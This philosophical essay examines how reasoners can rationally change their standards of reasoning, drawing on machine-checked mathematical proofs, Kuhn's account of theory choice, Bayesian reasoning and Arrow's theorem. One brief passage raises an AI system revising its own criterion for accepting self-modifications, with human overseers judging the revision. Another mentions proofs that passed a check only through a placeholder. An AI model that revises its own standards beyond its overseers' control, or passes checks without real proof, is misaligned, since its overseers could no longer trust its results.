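# Judging New Standards of Reasoning by the Standards They Replace

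## What does it mean to judge a standard by the one it replaces?

A standard of reasoning is a rule, criterion or weighting that a reasoner uses to decide what to believe or which theory to prefer. Examples include a court's burden of proof and a scientist's habit of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. A reasoner who considers replacing a standard needs some standard for judging the replacement, but the old one may itself be at fault, and the reasoner has not yet accepted the new one. Philosophers of science face this problem when they ask how a scientific community moves from one way of assessing theories to another. So do formal epistemologists, who study rational belief with mathematical tools, and philosophers who ask how anyone can choose to become a person with different values.

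Suppose, for example, that mathematicians accept a theorem only if a human referee can follow its proof. They want what the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls "transferability", which means that an expert becomes convinced of the conclusion just by considering each of the steps (reported in Weatherall and Wolfson 2026, *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*). Someone then proposes that they also accept theorems whose proofs a computer has checked but no human can follow.

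The proposal has become realistic. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every inference in a Lean proof against a few axioms. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof.

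Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews in which the mathematician Daniel Litt gives two reasons why people can fail to follow a proof. Perhaps nobody has explained it well enough yet, or perhaps it is so complex that a human lifetime is too short to read it. The example concerns proofs too complex to read in a lifetime, but the Riemann proof may well turn out to have lacked only a good explanation.

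### Changing a belief and changing a standard

Suppose a referee finds a counterexample to a lemma in a submitted proof and withdraws her approval. She has learned a fact and changed her mind about a theorem, but she still decides by the same rule.

A journal can also apply the same rule with more care. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts how twelve referees for *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years checking Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, and declared themselves 99% sure of it. If they had found an error in the third year, nobody would have concluded that mathematicians had a new idea of proof, only that the referees had applied the old one very thoroughly.

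A mathematician who starts accepting theorems on the output of a proof checker's kernel, knowing that nobody can follow the proofs, has changed her standards. She can do this without learning anything new or correcting a mistake. As a rough test, if two mathematicians have the same information and neither has made a mistake, but they still disagree about whether to accept a theorem, then their standards differ.

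The test is only as precise as the description of the old standard. A referee who lets a computer do one long multiplication breaks the rule "follow every step yourself" but keeps the rule "make sure that every step is right". *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) ranks proofs in steps, from those a person has grasped as a whole to certificates no one has seen. It puts the turning point where human understanding is lost, however much machinery came in at earlier steps. That seems a sensible place to draw the line here. Anyone who wants to deny that a standard has changed can usually describe the old one in vaguer terms ("we only ever wanted good evidence"), but the vaguer rule settles fewer cases.

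### Three possible judges

A proposal to change a standard of proof is in effect a proposal to accept a set of theorems, and we can check their proofs against both the old standard and the new one. We can't check the proposal itself this way, because a standard of proof applies to proofs and the proposal isn't one.

The batch fails the old standard by definition, whatever the theorems are. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at Wisconsin, took roughly this position in the interviews that Head Topics summarises, all recorded before Alpöge's announcement. For him, a 20-billion-token Lean proof that nobody could read would not be a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

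The batch passes by the new standard, again by definition. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described in the same interviews how he would check the formal statement, run the proof through several independent kernels and compare the results. He thought the proof would be a major achievement if confidence in its correctness was high, even if no one understood it at first. A sceptic will want to know why the kernels deserve that confidence. Mint reports that two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These are useful, but they are proofs of the disputed kind. Someone who doubts machine checking gains nothing from them unless a person can follow them, in which case the doubter is relying on the old standard.

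Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* concedes that having one computer check another's work sounds circular. It answers that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. This is a good answer, but it relies on a third standard. It persuades people who want few errors, which is different from insisting on a human reader or a kernel.

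The third standard, stated explicitly, is to prefer whichever rule leads mathematicians to accept the fewest false theorems. But a mathematician who accepts no theorems accepts no false ones, so the standard must also give some credit for truths, and there are several ways to do that. Suppose the old rule lets in 100 theorems, 2 of them false, and the new rule lets in 1,000, 5 of them false. The old rule does better by number of errors, while the new rule does better by proportion, at 0.5% against 2%. Another option is to award one point for each true theorem and deduct *w* points for each false one. The old rule then scores 98 − 2*w* and the new rule scores 995 − 5*w*, so the new rule wins unless *w* is 299 or more. The number *w* expresses how much a reasoner values avoiding falsehoods compared with believing truths, and neither refereeing nor checking proofs with a kernel can determine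 what it should be.

Counting false theorems is also a problem, because people need some standard of proof to find out which theorems are false. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) describe a case from August 2026, when OpenAI released a machine-checked counterexample to a conjecture of the mathematician Alain Connes. Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups in the construction lack a property that the conjecture requires. Others disputed the critique, and four weeks later mathematicians had still not settled the matter. The kernel can't be used to decide whether this counts as a false theorem, because it establishes only that a formal statement follows from the axioms, not that the statement means what mathematicians meant by the question. A mechanical comparison would need a formal version of the question, and then someone would have to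 judge whether that version was faithful. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that the regress always stops at a human judgement.

Human readers are also an unreliable reference point. The number theorist Andrew Granville suspects problems even in some well-known and much-scrutinised human proofs, according to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*. Some errors would count as errors both to people who favour human referees and to those who favour Lean's kernel. For example, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs, all of which had compiled, because they used a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. Counting errors works well where the two standards agree but becomes contentious where they disagree, which is where mathematicians wanted it to help.

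### The problem in steps

The difficulty generalises beyond mathematics. Each step below carries a note on the kind of answer that denies it.

1. A reasoner who changes a standard on rational grounds has first judged the change to be an improvement, and every judgement uses some standard. *Denied by* answers on which a person can reasonably make a change in order to discover what it brings, without first judging it an improvement.
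2. The standard she uses is the old one, the new one or a third. This only lists the options, and most answers leave it alone.
3. The old standard cannot supply the grounds. Either the change fails by it, or she already suspects it and has no business leaning on its approval. *Denied by* answers on which a standard's own failures can give reasons for replacing it.
4. The new standard cannot supply the grounds, because she has not yet accepted it. *Denied by* answers on which she can act on a partial grasp of a value that she is still acquiring.
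5. A third standard helps only if she has grounds for trusting it, and assessing those grounds takes a standard, which returns her to step 2. *Denied by* answers that appeal to values both sides already hold and neither side questions.
6. So nobody changes a standard on rational grounds. Someone who accepts this conclusion has to explain such changes by training, persuasion or the retirement of the old guard, a view that many readers have found, rightly or wrongly, in the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

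The question arises for an AI system that can change how it reasons, because it might revise the criterion it uses to decide which changes to keep. Koch argues in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) that either the old criterion authorises such a revision or another one does, and if another one does, its relation to the old one must be explained. The people who oversee the system also face the question, since they must approve or refuse the revision by their own standards.

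### Standards as means and standards as ends

The strength of the argument depends on why the reasoner holds the standard. If mathematicians insist on a human referee because referees catch errors, the requirement is a means to an end, and they can test it by asking whether referees catch more errors than kernels do. Hales seems to have reasoned this way. After the verdict of 99%, he decided that only a machine could settle the matter, and his project to produce a formal proof ran from 2003 to 2014, according to Xataka. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, calls the computer "extraordinarily picky, way pickier than I am" in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, and he expects that a proof the computer accepts will very probably satisfy him. People who hold the old rule as a means can have good grounds, by their own standards, for giving it up, because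 they keep the same aim and have only learned something new about kernels.

But they may insist on a human referee because they want somebody to understand why the theorem is true. In that case, error counts have no bearing on the requirement. Weatherall and Wolfson retell a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav that helps separate the two attitudes. Imagine an oracle that could tell you whether any mathematical proposition is true. A mathematician who valued proofs only as protection against error could consult the oracle and stop writing them. Rav thought the oracle would doom mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. His reason partly treats proof as a means to new ideas, so one could in principle test it by checking whether mathematicians stopped inventing concepts once they used the oracle. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) comes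 closer to valuing understanding for its own sake. It argues that a machine-verified proof that no human can read carries a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and is "an intellectual dead end".

Many mathematicians probably hold the rule for both reasons. Kontorovich praises the computer's pickiness, then adds that he does not yet understand the Riemann proof and will have to do the work. One natural response is to split the rule in two, so that passing a kernel's check is enough for a theorem to be accepted as true, but it counts as explained only once a human has read the proof. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) supports the split insofar as it treats establishing a result and understanding why it holds as distinct achievements.

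Splitting removes much of the conflict, but it doesn't help an institution that must give one answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, must either pay or withhold the million dollars it offers for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Its rules require publication in a qualifying journal, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. If the institute asks what the rules were for, it may find several aims, which are themselves standards that someone could propose to change.

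### Before the change and after it

A reasoner can judge a change in her standards prospectively, by the standards she holds before the change, or retrospectively, by those she has acquired since. For example, a mathematician might vote at thirty against accepting machine-checked proofs that nobody can follow, lose the vote, spend her career working with such proofs, and at sixty think the reform was obviously right. Her later approval is weak evidence that the reform was right, because she might well have approved of a worse rule if her profession had trained her in it just as thoroughly. Her earlier opposition is also weak evidence against the reform if her only reason was that the new proofs broke the old rule, since proofs admitted under an excellent new rule would have broken it too.

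The older woman has seen thirty years of theorems stand or fall, and her verdict reflects both that information and her new standard. To separate the two, one can ask what she would have concluded at age thirty if she had been given the information but kept her old standard. If the information would have changed her vote, then the case for the reform required only evidence that had not yet come in, not the new standard.

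Something like this may be happening with the Riemann proof. Within five days of its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had cut it to 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, has since set out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Two expositions in ordinary mathematical language run to more than a thousand pages each, though AI did much of the work on them and no full independent human review had taken place by the start of December. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. If people finish working through the proof themselves, the mathematicians who trusted the kernels in November will have been right by the old standard as well as the new one, and even a strict believer in referees will have some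 evidence that kernels are reliable. People can never confirm a proof this way if it is too long to read in a lifetime. To accept one, a mathematician who holds the old standard would have to extrapolate from the proofs that people have managed to follow, and she has never accepted extrapolation, however well supported, as proof.

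## Do rival scientific schools share standards, and do shared standards settle the choice?

The argument that nobody changes a standard on rational grounds fails if two rival schools share a standard that neither questions, because they can use it to judge changes to their other standards. Thomas Kuhn gave two answers on whether scientists on opposite sides of a major dispute share such a standard. In 1962 he argued that each side supplies many of the criteria by which it judges itself. In 1977 he argued that both sides hold the same values but apply them differently. The two answers need separate treatment because an objection to one may not refute the other.

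### Criteria that come with the theory

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "paradigm" for the theory, methods and standards that a scientific community works with. Scientists learn these together, so those who give up the theory often give up some of the standards as well.

Kuhn's best example is gravity. Many seventeenth-century natural philosophers had agreed to explain nature by the size, shape, position and motion of small particles, which could act on each other only by contact. By that rule, an attraction between distant bodies explained no more than the older claim that a stone falls because of its "nature", which explained nothing. Newton and many of his successors therefore looked for a mechanical cause of gravity, and others rejected his theory because it lacked one. Nobody found the cause, but physicists could not do without the theory. By the middle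 of the eighteenth century, almost all of them treated gravity as a basic property of matter. They had changed their idea of a good explanation to fit a theory they wanted to keep. Kuhn says that standards neither rose nor declined in this change. He adds that Einstein later explained gravitational attraction, which brought physics back towards the older standard.

Kuhn concluded that debates between paradigms are partly circular: "Each group uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defence." For instance, a Newtonian points to the successful predictions of the theory of gravity, while a follower of Descartes objects that the theory gives no mechanism. Kuhn thought such arguments might win people over by showing what scientific work would be like under the new paradigm, but could not compel anyone who rejected their premises to accept the conclusion, even as probable. He therefore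 recognised no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community.

The circularity is only partial. Kuhn describes each paradigm as more or less satisfying the criteria its own supporters set and falling short on a few of those its opponents set, so the two schools must agree on a good deal. He also observed that rival paradigms leave different problems unsolved, so scientists must ask which problems matter more. They could disagree about that even with identical lists of criteria.

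Kuhn called successive traditions "incommensurable", meaning they lack a common measure. He also thought that words change meaning between them. Newton's "mass", for example, is always conserved, while Einstein's can turn into energy. But standards can differ even when meanings do not. Two physicists could understand each other perfectly and still disagree about whether to accept an attraction that nobody can explain.

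### Five values on one list

Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, named five epistemic values, that is, features that make a theory better as a piece of knowledge:

- *Accuracy*: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- *Consistency*: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
- *Scope*: it covers more than the facts it was designed to explain.
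- *Simplicity*: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- *Fruitfulness*: it leads scientists to new phenomena or new relationships.

The list is incomplete and deliberately ordinary. Kuhn agreed with traditional philosophers of science that such criteria give scientists a shared basis for choosing theories. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* observes that he no longer spoke of circularity when discussing them. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers could both have accepted all five criteria.

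They would then have run into two difficulties. One is that each value is imprecise. Kuhn says that whether Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's depends on what an astronomer counts. Predicting a planet's position on a given night took about as much labour in either system. But to explain the broad features of planetary motion, such as the way planets periodically seem to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Kuhn thought this second kind of simplicity was vital to Kepler and Galileo, while professional astronomers, who spent their time calculating positions, more naturally judged simplicity by the labour of calculation.

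*Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* argues that scientists can clear up an ambiguity like this by talking to each other. That seems right, but once the astronomers have separated the two kinds of simplicity, they still have to decide how much each counts.

The other difficulty is that the values can favour different theories. Contemporary physicists relied on a stationary, central earth to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds drift slowly across the sky. A moving earth contradicted those explanations, so Ptolemy's theory was better on consistency, while Copernicus's was better on the second kind of simplicity. Accuracy did not settle the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn points out that Kepler would not have revised it unless he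 already had other reasons to put the sun at the centre.

Even a single value, such as accuracy, can favor both of two rival theories. Phlogiston theorists held that things burn because they contain a substance, phlogiston, and release it. The rival oxygen theory could account for the weights of the substances in a reaction, which phlogiston theorists had hardly attempted. But phlogiston theorists could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, by supposing that all metals contain phlogiston. Each theory was accurate about something the other left out, so a chemist who wanted the more accurate theory had to decide which facts were more important.

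Kuhn had described the same dispute differently in 1962. He said then that chemists had regarded explaining the qualities of substances as part of their job, and that Lavoisier's reform left them less able to do it. In his account, they then changed their standards so that this failure no longer counted against a theory. By 1977 he was describing the dispute as a disagreement over how to apply a shared standard. Both descriptions fit, because chemists who ask about weights and chemists who ask about qualities can both value accuracy. Rival schools can share a value like this partly because it doesn't settle the point on which they differ.

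### The same scores, two verdicts

Suppose two scientists agree on what each value means and on how well theories A and B do on three of them, marked out of ten. They disagree only about how much weight each value should get. The first gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and the other two values 0.15 each. The second gives accuracy 0.3 and the others 0.35 each.

| | Accuracy | Scope | Simplicity | First scientist's total | Second scientist's total |
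|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6.95 | 5.55 |
| Theory B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.30 | 6.70 |

The first scientist's total for A is 0.7 × 8 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.15 × 4 = 6.95. She chooses A and he chooses B, although they have the same information and neither has made a mistake. If the two lesser values always get equal weight, A wins when the weight on accuracy is above 5/9, or about 0.56. Two scientists who gave accuracy weights as different as 0.6 and 0.9 would therefore both choose A. Everyone would choose a new theory that scored 9, 8 and 8, because it beats both rivals on every value.

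Agreement on values thus settles some choices but not others. Real scientists do not put numbers on their weightings, and philosophers dispute whether any neutral rule could combine the rankings, partly because of Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. The example illustrates Kuhn's point even with exact numbers.

### Asking which weighting has worked

The two scientists could check whose weighting has the better record, but to compare the records they would have to weight accuracy, scope and simplicity, which is what they wanted the records to teach them. Suppose they go through past disputes, work out which theory each weighting would have picked, and see how those theories turned out over the next fifty years. The first scientist's picks average 8 for accuracy, 5 for scope and 4 for simplicity, and the second scientist's average 6, 7 and 7, the same numbers as in the table. Each scientist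 scores the records with their own weighting, so she concludes that her picks did better by 6.95 to 6.30, and he concludes that his did better by 6.70 to 5.55. If they adopt a third weighting just for judging records, somebody can ask why they chose that one.

The exercise is still useful, because a weighting can do badly by its own measure. Suppose the theories that looked most accurate at the start later scored only 5 for accuracy, perhaps because their inventors had fitted them too closely to the early data. The first scientist's record is then worth 4.85 by her own weights, and she should reconsider them. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober have shown that statisticians face this kind of trade-off, since a simpler model can fit the existing data less well but tends to fit future data better. Someone who cares only about long-run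 accuracy therefore has a reason to give simplicity some weight now. She can learn that from history, but she can't learn from it how much scope is worth compared with accuracy once all the results are in.

In a real historical case, the two scientists would also have to agree on the scores. A chemist looking back from 1850 might have called the choice of oxygen over phlogiston a complete success, partly because chemists had stopped expecting a theory to explain why metals are alike. By the older standard, the success came with a loss, some of which chemists recovered only when quantum mechanics helped them explain the colours and other qualities of substances. Anyone scoring the episode has to decide which problems were more important to solve, and in Kuhn's account the rival schools already disagreed about that.

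### The charge of irrationality

Many philosophers read the 1962 book as saying that scientists change their theories for no good reason. *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* counts Dudley Shapere, Israel Scheffler and Imre Lakatos among the critics who thought Kuhn gave reason too small a role. Some accused him of making theory choice "a matter of mob psychology". Kuhn replied that such reports showed "total misunderstanding". He said that scientists do have reasons, the familiar ones on his list. He had said little about them in the book because he agreed with everyone else about their importance.

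He denied that the reasons dictate a single answer. He thought the criteria work as values that influence a choice, not as rules that determine it, so two people can reason well from the same values and choose different theories. He even thought this useful, because a new theory may fail, and a community spreads its risk when some members back the new theory while others continue to work on the old one.

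Some choices are still irrational on this view. *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* reconstructs a minimum rule from Kuhn's writings, that a scientist should choose a theory if it is better than its rival on some value and no worse on the rest. Someone who prefers the less consistent of two otherwise equal theories defeats her own purpose as a scientist. In a postscript to his book, Kuhn added that when values conflict, most scientists care above all about the ability to set up and solve puzzles. He claimed that later theories do this better than earlier ones, and for that reason called himself a believer in scientific progress. But he denied that later theories come closer to describing what is really there.

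This answers the charge of mob psychology, but it doesn't show that the reasons are strong enough to settle a dispute. Kuhn admits that scientists can disagree about which theory solves puzzles better. They usually end up agreeing, though, and Paul Hoyningen-Huene suggests this is because arguments for one theory pile up until it wins under every individual's system of values. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* objects that the arguments may pile up only because people have already started working on that theory. It proposes instead that scientists agree when one theory has all the virtues to a higher degree than any rival, like the theory with 9, 8 and 8 above. Its examples include Newton's physics against Descartes's and Darwin's theory against creationism.

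A follower of Descartes could have faulted Newton's theory on consistency, because it conflicted with the accepted view that bodies act only by contact. He would also have complained that it lacked a mechanism, which isn't on Kuhn's list of standards. People who no longer ask for a mechanism find Newton's theory better by every standard, but they stopped asking partly because they had accepted the theory. If this is typical, a unanimous verdict may come after a change of standards, in which case it can't be the reason for the change.

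### Are the criteria ours to choose?

The philosopher of science John Norton (2012), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, thinks that Kuhn's reply invites the charge it was meant to answer. He blames the word "values", because people usually value things for their own sake, whereas scientists should want simplicity only if it helps them to find true theories. People are also free, within limits, to choose their values. A pacifist and a militarist may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to go to war. Scientists who want the truth don't have this freedom, because the world determines which criteria work. Reading entrails, for example, is a bad method even in a community that values it.

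According to Norton, Kuhn should have explained why his criteria are good guides to the truth. Kuhn had said that he could not explain why science succeeds so well, and that this was another way of saying he had not solved the problem of induction, the problem of justifying inferences from past experience. Norton thinks Kuhn gave up too soon. An inconsistent theory contains at least one false statement, so anyone who wants the truth has a reason to avoid inconsistency, even without a solution to the problem of induction.

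Norton thinks that when scientists appeal to simplicity successfully, they are relying on particular facts about the subject, not on a general rule that simple theories are more likely to be true. In the Copernican case, the planets all appear to wobble in step because we watch them from a moving earth. An astronomer can work out the earth's motion from the apparent path of one planet and then check that the same motion shows up in the others. Ptolemy's followers had to treat the match as a coincidence. On this account, part of what people admired as the simplicity or harmony of the new system was evidence for it.

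*Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* suggests how Kuhn might answer. On its reading, Kuhn held that science is the pursuit of theories with these features, so the values are the goals of science and not a means to some further goal. Scientists could not give up accuracy and go on doing science, any more than chess players could stop caring about checkmate. That limits scientists' freedom, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to do science instead of a rival activity with different values, so it doesn't answer Norton's complaint. Kuhn came closer to answering it when he wrote, in a passage Norton quotes, that scientists learn their values partly from experience.

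Norton's objection does change the numerical example. If the scientists want only true theories, their weightings are not matters of taste, and at least one of the two is a worse guide than it could be. But they may have no way of knowing which. An astronomer in 1550 had to decide whether the harmony of the planets was better evidence than the behaviour of falling stones. The answer, by Norton's own account, depends on background facts, and one of those facts was whether the earth could move, which was the matter in dispute. Norton gives good reasons to think there was a right answer. Kuhn could accept that and still say that reasonable astronomers would have disagreed about what it was.

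### Disagreement about probabilities

Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, tries to show how much of this disagreement fits into ordinary probability theory. He uses Bayes's theorem, which gives the probability of a theory in the light of new evidence. For two theories A and B and evidence E, the theorem implies:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

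The first ratio on the right compares the theories' prior probabilities, which measure how plausible they were before the evidence came in. The second compares how probable each theory made the evidence. Every term also depends on background knowledge, which the formula omits for brevity.

Kuhn was willing to suppose that each scientist uses some procedure of this kind, but he asked whether all rational scientists must use the same one. Salmon answers that they can use the same formula and still disagree, because they put different numbers into it. He places simplicity, consistency and part of fruitfulness among the prior probabilities. A prior should be a scientist's best estimate of how often theories of that kind have succeeded. A scientist who gives great weight to simplicity is therefore claiming that simple theories in the field have tended to do well. That may be true in physics and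 false in psychology, where Salmon cites a critic who found Freud's theory of slips of the tongue too simple to believe.

If two people differ only in their priors, evidence can bring them together. Salmon gives the example of a coin that comes up heads 63 times in 100 tosses, then considers 500 tosses with the same proportion of heads. Suppose the coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and someone starts out thinking it ten times as likely to be fair. The 100 tosses are about 25 times as likely with the biased coin, so she now favours bias by about 2.5 to 1. After 500 tosses the factor is about ten million, and she favours bias by about a million to one. A friend who suspected the coin from the start would reach practically the same conclusion. On this view, some of the disagreement Kuhn described is temporary.

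The friends do agree on how likely each result is for each kind of coin, but astronomers could not always agree on such likelihoods. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift during the year. The best observers of the sixteenth century saw no shift, and astronomers did not detect one until the nineteenth. The earlier failure to see a shift was strong evidence against Copernicus if the stars were fairly close, but not if they were so far away that his theory also predicted no visible shift. Salmon adds the assumption about distance to the theory and asks how plausible the two are together. That is a reasonable way to organise the dispute, but it puts the disagreement back into the priors, where the observation can no longer reduce it.

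Salmon also admits that he assumes, without argument, that the parties share the same background knowledge. Much of Kuhn's 1962 thesis survives because rival schools may not share it. Copernicus will seem implausible from the start to an astronomer who counts the physics of a stationary earth as background knowledge, but not to one who doubts that physics. Yet the Bayesian approach also weakens Kuhn's thesis. A follower of Descartes who refused to accept gravity without a mechanism was applying a standard of explanation, but he also believed that bodies act only by contact, and that belief was open to evidence. When physicists gave it up after decades of success with Newton's theory, they may have been revising their beliefs about the world as much as their standards.

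Scope, one of the five values, doesn't fit into the formula. A theory isn't more probable because its scope is wider, and it can't be more probable than a narrower theory that it implies. Salmon says that scientists prefer wider scope because they want more information, although they may hold back if the evidence is weak. Suppose two scientists agree that a cautious theory has a probability of 0.9 and that a bold one, which would tell them three times as much, has a probability of 0.6. Accepting the cautious theory earns one point if it is true, accepting the bold one earns three if it is true, and accepting a false theory loses *k* points. The cautious theory is then worth 0.9 − 0.1*k* on average and the bold one 1.8 − 0.4*k*, so the cautious theory is the better choice if *k* is more than 3. Like the *w* in the scoring of theorems, *k* is a number the two scientists can disagree about however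 much evidence they share.

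## Can different weightings of the same values be combined into one neutral verdict?

The philosopher Samir Okasha argued in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011) that, on assumptions that look harmless, no acceptable fixed procedure can combine rankings of theories by separate values, such as accuracy and simplicity, into one overall order. With such a procedure, two scientists who weight those values differently could accept the result without first agreeing on weights, as long as both thought the procedure fair.

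### Values as voters

Okasha borrowed his argument from social choice theory, which studies how a group should decide when its members want different things. Residents of a town might each rank a school, a hospital and an airport, and the council needs a rule that turns their rankings into one for the town. Okasha treats each epistemic value as a resident and each theory as something the town could build. Here is how three values might rank three theories:

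| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Scope | B | C | A |
| Simplicity | C | A | B |

Majority voting among the values, the obvious rule, can fail to pick a best theory. Suppose theory A beats theory B on accuracy and simplicity, B beats theory C on accuracy and scope, and C beats A on scope and simplicity. Whichever theory a scientist picks, another beats it on two of the three values.

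Unequal votes don't help. If each value has less than half the votes, any two can outvote the third and the cycle comes back. If accuracy has more than half, the cycle disappears, but then the other two values matter only when accuracy is tied.

Majority voting is just one rule, and a better one might exist. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about every rule that turns individual rankings into an overall ranking. In Okasha's version for theories, the rule has to meet four conditions:

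- *Any combination of rankings*: it gives an overall ranking however the separate values rank the theories.
- *Unanimity*: if every value puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of A and B depends only on how each value orders those two, and not on where C comes.
- *No dictator*: there is no value whose strict preference between two theories always settles their overall order.

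With three or more theories, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails because it gives no ranking in cases like the one in the table. Awarding points for each place always gives a ranking, but it violates independence. Suppose a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. Three values rank the theories A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B beats A by 7 points to 6. Now suppose C turns out to do worse on the last two values, so they rank the theories B, A, C. A then beats B by 8 points to 7, although every value still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

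A neutral rule, one that treats the three values alike and the theories alike, cannot satisfy both independence and unanimity and still rank the theories consistently. Under independence, whenever two values favour one theory and the third favours its rival, the rule must always follow the two, always follow the one, or always tie the theories. Every pair in the table splits two to one, so following the two produces the cycle and following the one produces the same cycle backwards. The rule must therefore tie the theories whenever the values split this way. But suppose accuracy ranks the theories A, B, C, scope ranks them A, C, B, and simplicity ranks them B, A, C. A and B split two to one and therefore tie, as do B and C, so A and C must tie as well. Yet all three values put A above C, so unanimity requires A to win.

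Arrow's proof is harder because it doesn't assume that the rule treats the values alike. Rules that favour some values over others fail too, unless they make one value a dictator.

### Too many rules or none

Kuhn said that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing theories. He meant that there are many acceptable algorithms, each with its own weights, and no good way to choose between them. Okasha points out that the claim could also mean that there are no acceptable algorithms, which is what Arrow's theorem suggests.

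Okasha thinks having no acceptable algorithm is worse than having too many. Someone who faces too many can look for further conditions to narrow them down, or can conclude that two scientists may use different algorithms and both be rational. Neither response helps if every algorithm breaks a minimal condition of rationality. The two scientists then have no neutral way to settle their disagreement, and no defensible way to make up their own minds.

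The theorem does not apply to a choice between two theories, and most of Kuhn's examples involve only two. But scientists often have more options. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* notes that even Kuhn's astronomical case included a third theory, Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets go round the sun and the sun goes round the earth.

When there are only two theories, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions, but the result depends on which values get a vote. If A is ahead on accuracy and scope and B is ahead on simplicity, A wins by two to one. Kuhn distinguished two kinds of simplicity, and if each gets a vote and B is ahead on both, the theories tie. Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, notes that philosophers have no principled way to decide which values get a vote. A school that would lose under one list of values can therefore propose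 another. Carl Hempel's list, for example, included support from more general theories, Bas van Fraassen's included elegance, and Helen Longino's included applicability to human needs.

One could also accept a dictator, a single value that overrides the others. An empiricist might let fit with the data decide every case in which the theories fit unequally well, and use simplicity only to break ties. Okasha objects that a theory can fit the data too closely, matching its errors as well. The proposal is also hardly neutral, since Stegenga reports that Marcel Weber would give fruitfulness the same priority. The two schools would have to agree on which value comes first before they could use the method.

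### Scores in place of rankings

The scientists in the earlier numerical example could add up their totals because they had marks out of ten. A ranking doesn't show whether A is slightly or vastly more accurate than B, or how a gain in accuracy compares with a loss in simplicity. The economist Amartya Sen showed that a society can escape Arrow's result if it has this kind of information about its members' welfare, and Okasha applies the idea to theories.

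Even if we know the size of the gaps on each scale, we can combine the scores only if they are also comparable across values. Suppose A is three points ahead of B on accuracy and two points behind on simplicity. If the units are arbitrary, somebody can multiply all the simplicity scores by ten, which puts A twenty points behind on simplicity.

Statisticians can sometimes put numbers on simplicity and fit. When they choose between equations for a set of data, they can measure simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters, and fit by the logarithm of the probability that the equation gives to the data. Hirotugu Akaike's rule subtracts the number of parameters from the fit. Say a straight line has two parameters and a fit of −110, while a parabola has three parameters and a fit of −108.5. The parabola wins, by −111.5 to −112. If the rule subtracted two points per parameter, the line would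 win, by −114 to −114.5. Akaike justified his penalty mathematically, on the assumption that the aim is to predict new data well. Someone who wants something else from a theory, such as a mechanism, can accept the mathematics and still reject the rule.

Scores can also be comparable in a weaker way. If accuracy and scope each have a natural zero, it makes sense to say that A is 15% more accurate than B and has 10% less scope, whatever the units. A scientist could then multiply the scores, which puts A ahead, since 1.15 × 0.9 is about 1.04. She could equally well square the scope scores before multiplying, which puts B ahead, since 1.15 × 0.81 is about 0.93. The power to which she raises each score acts as its weight, and both rules satisfy Arrow's conditions once we restate those conditions for scores that can't be negative.

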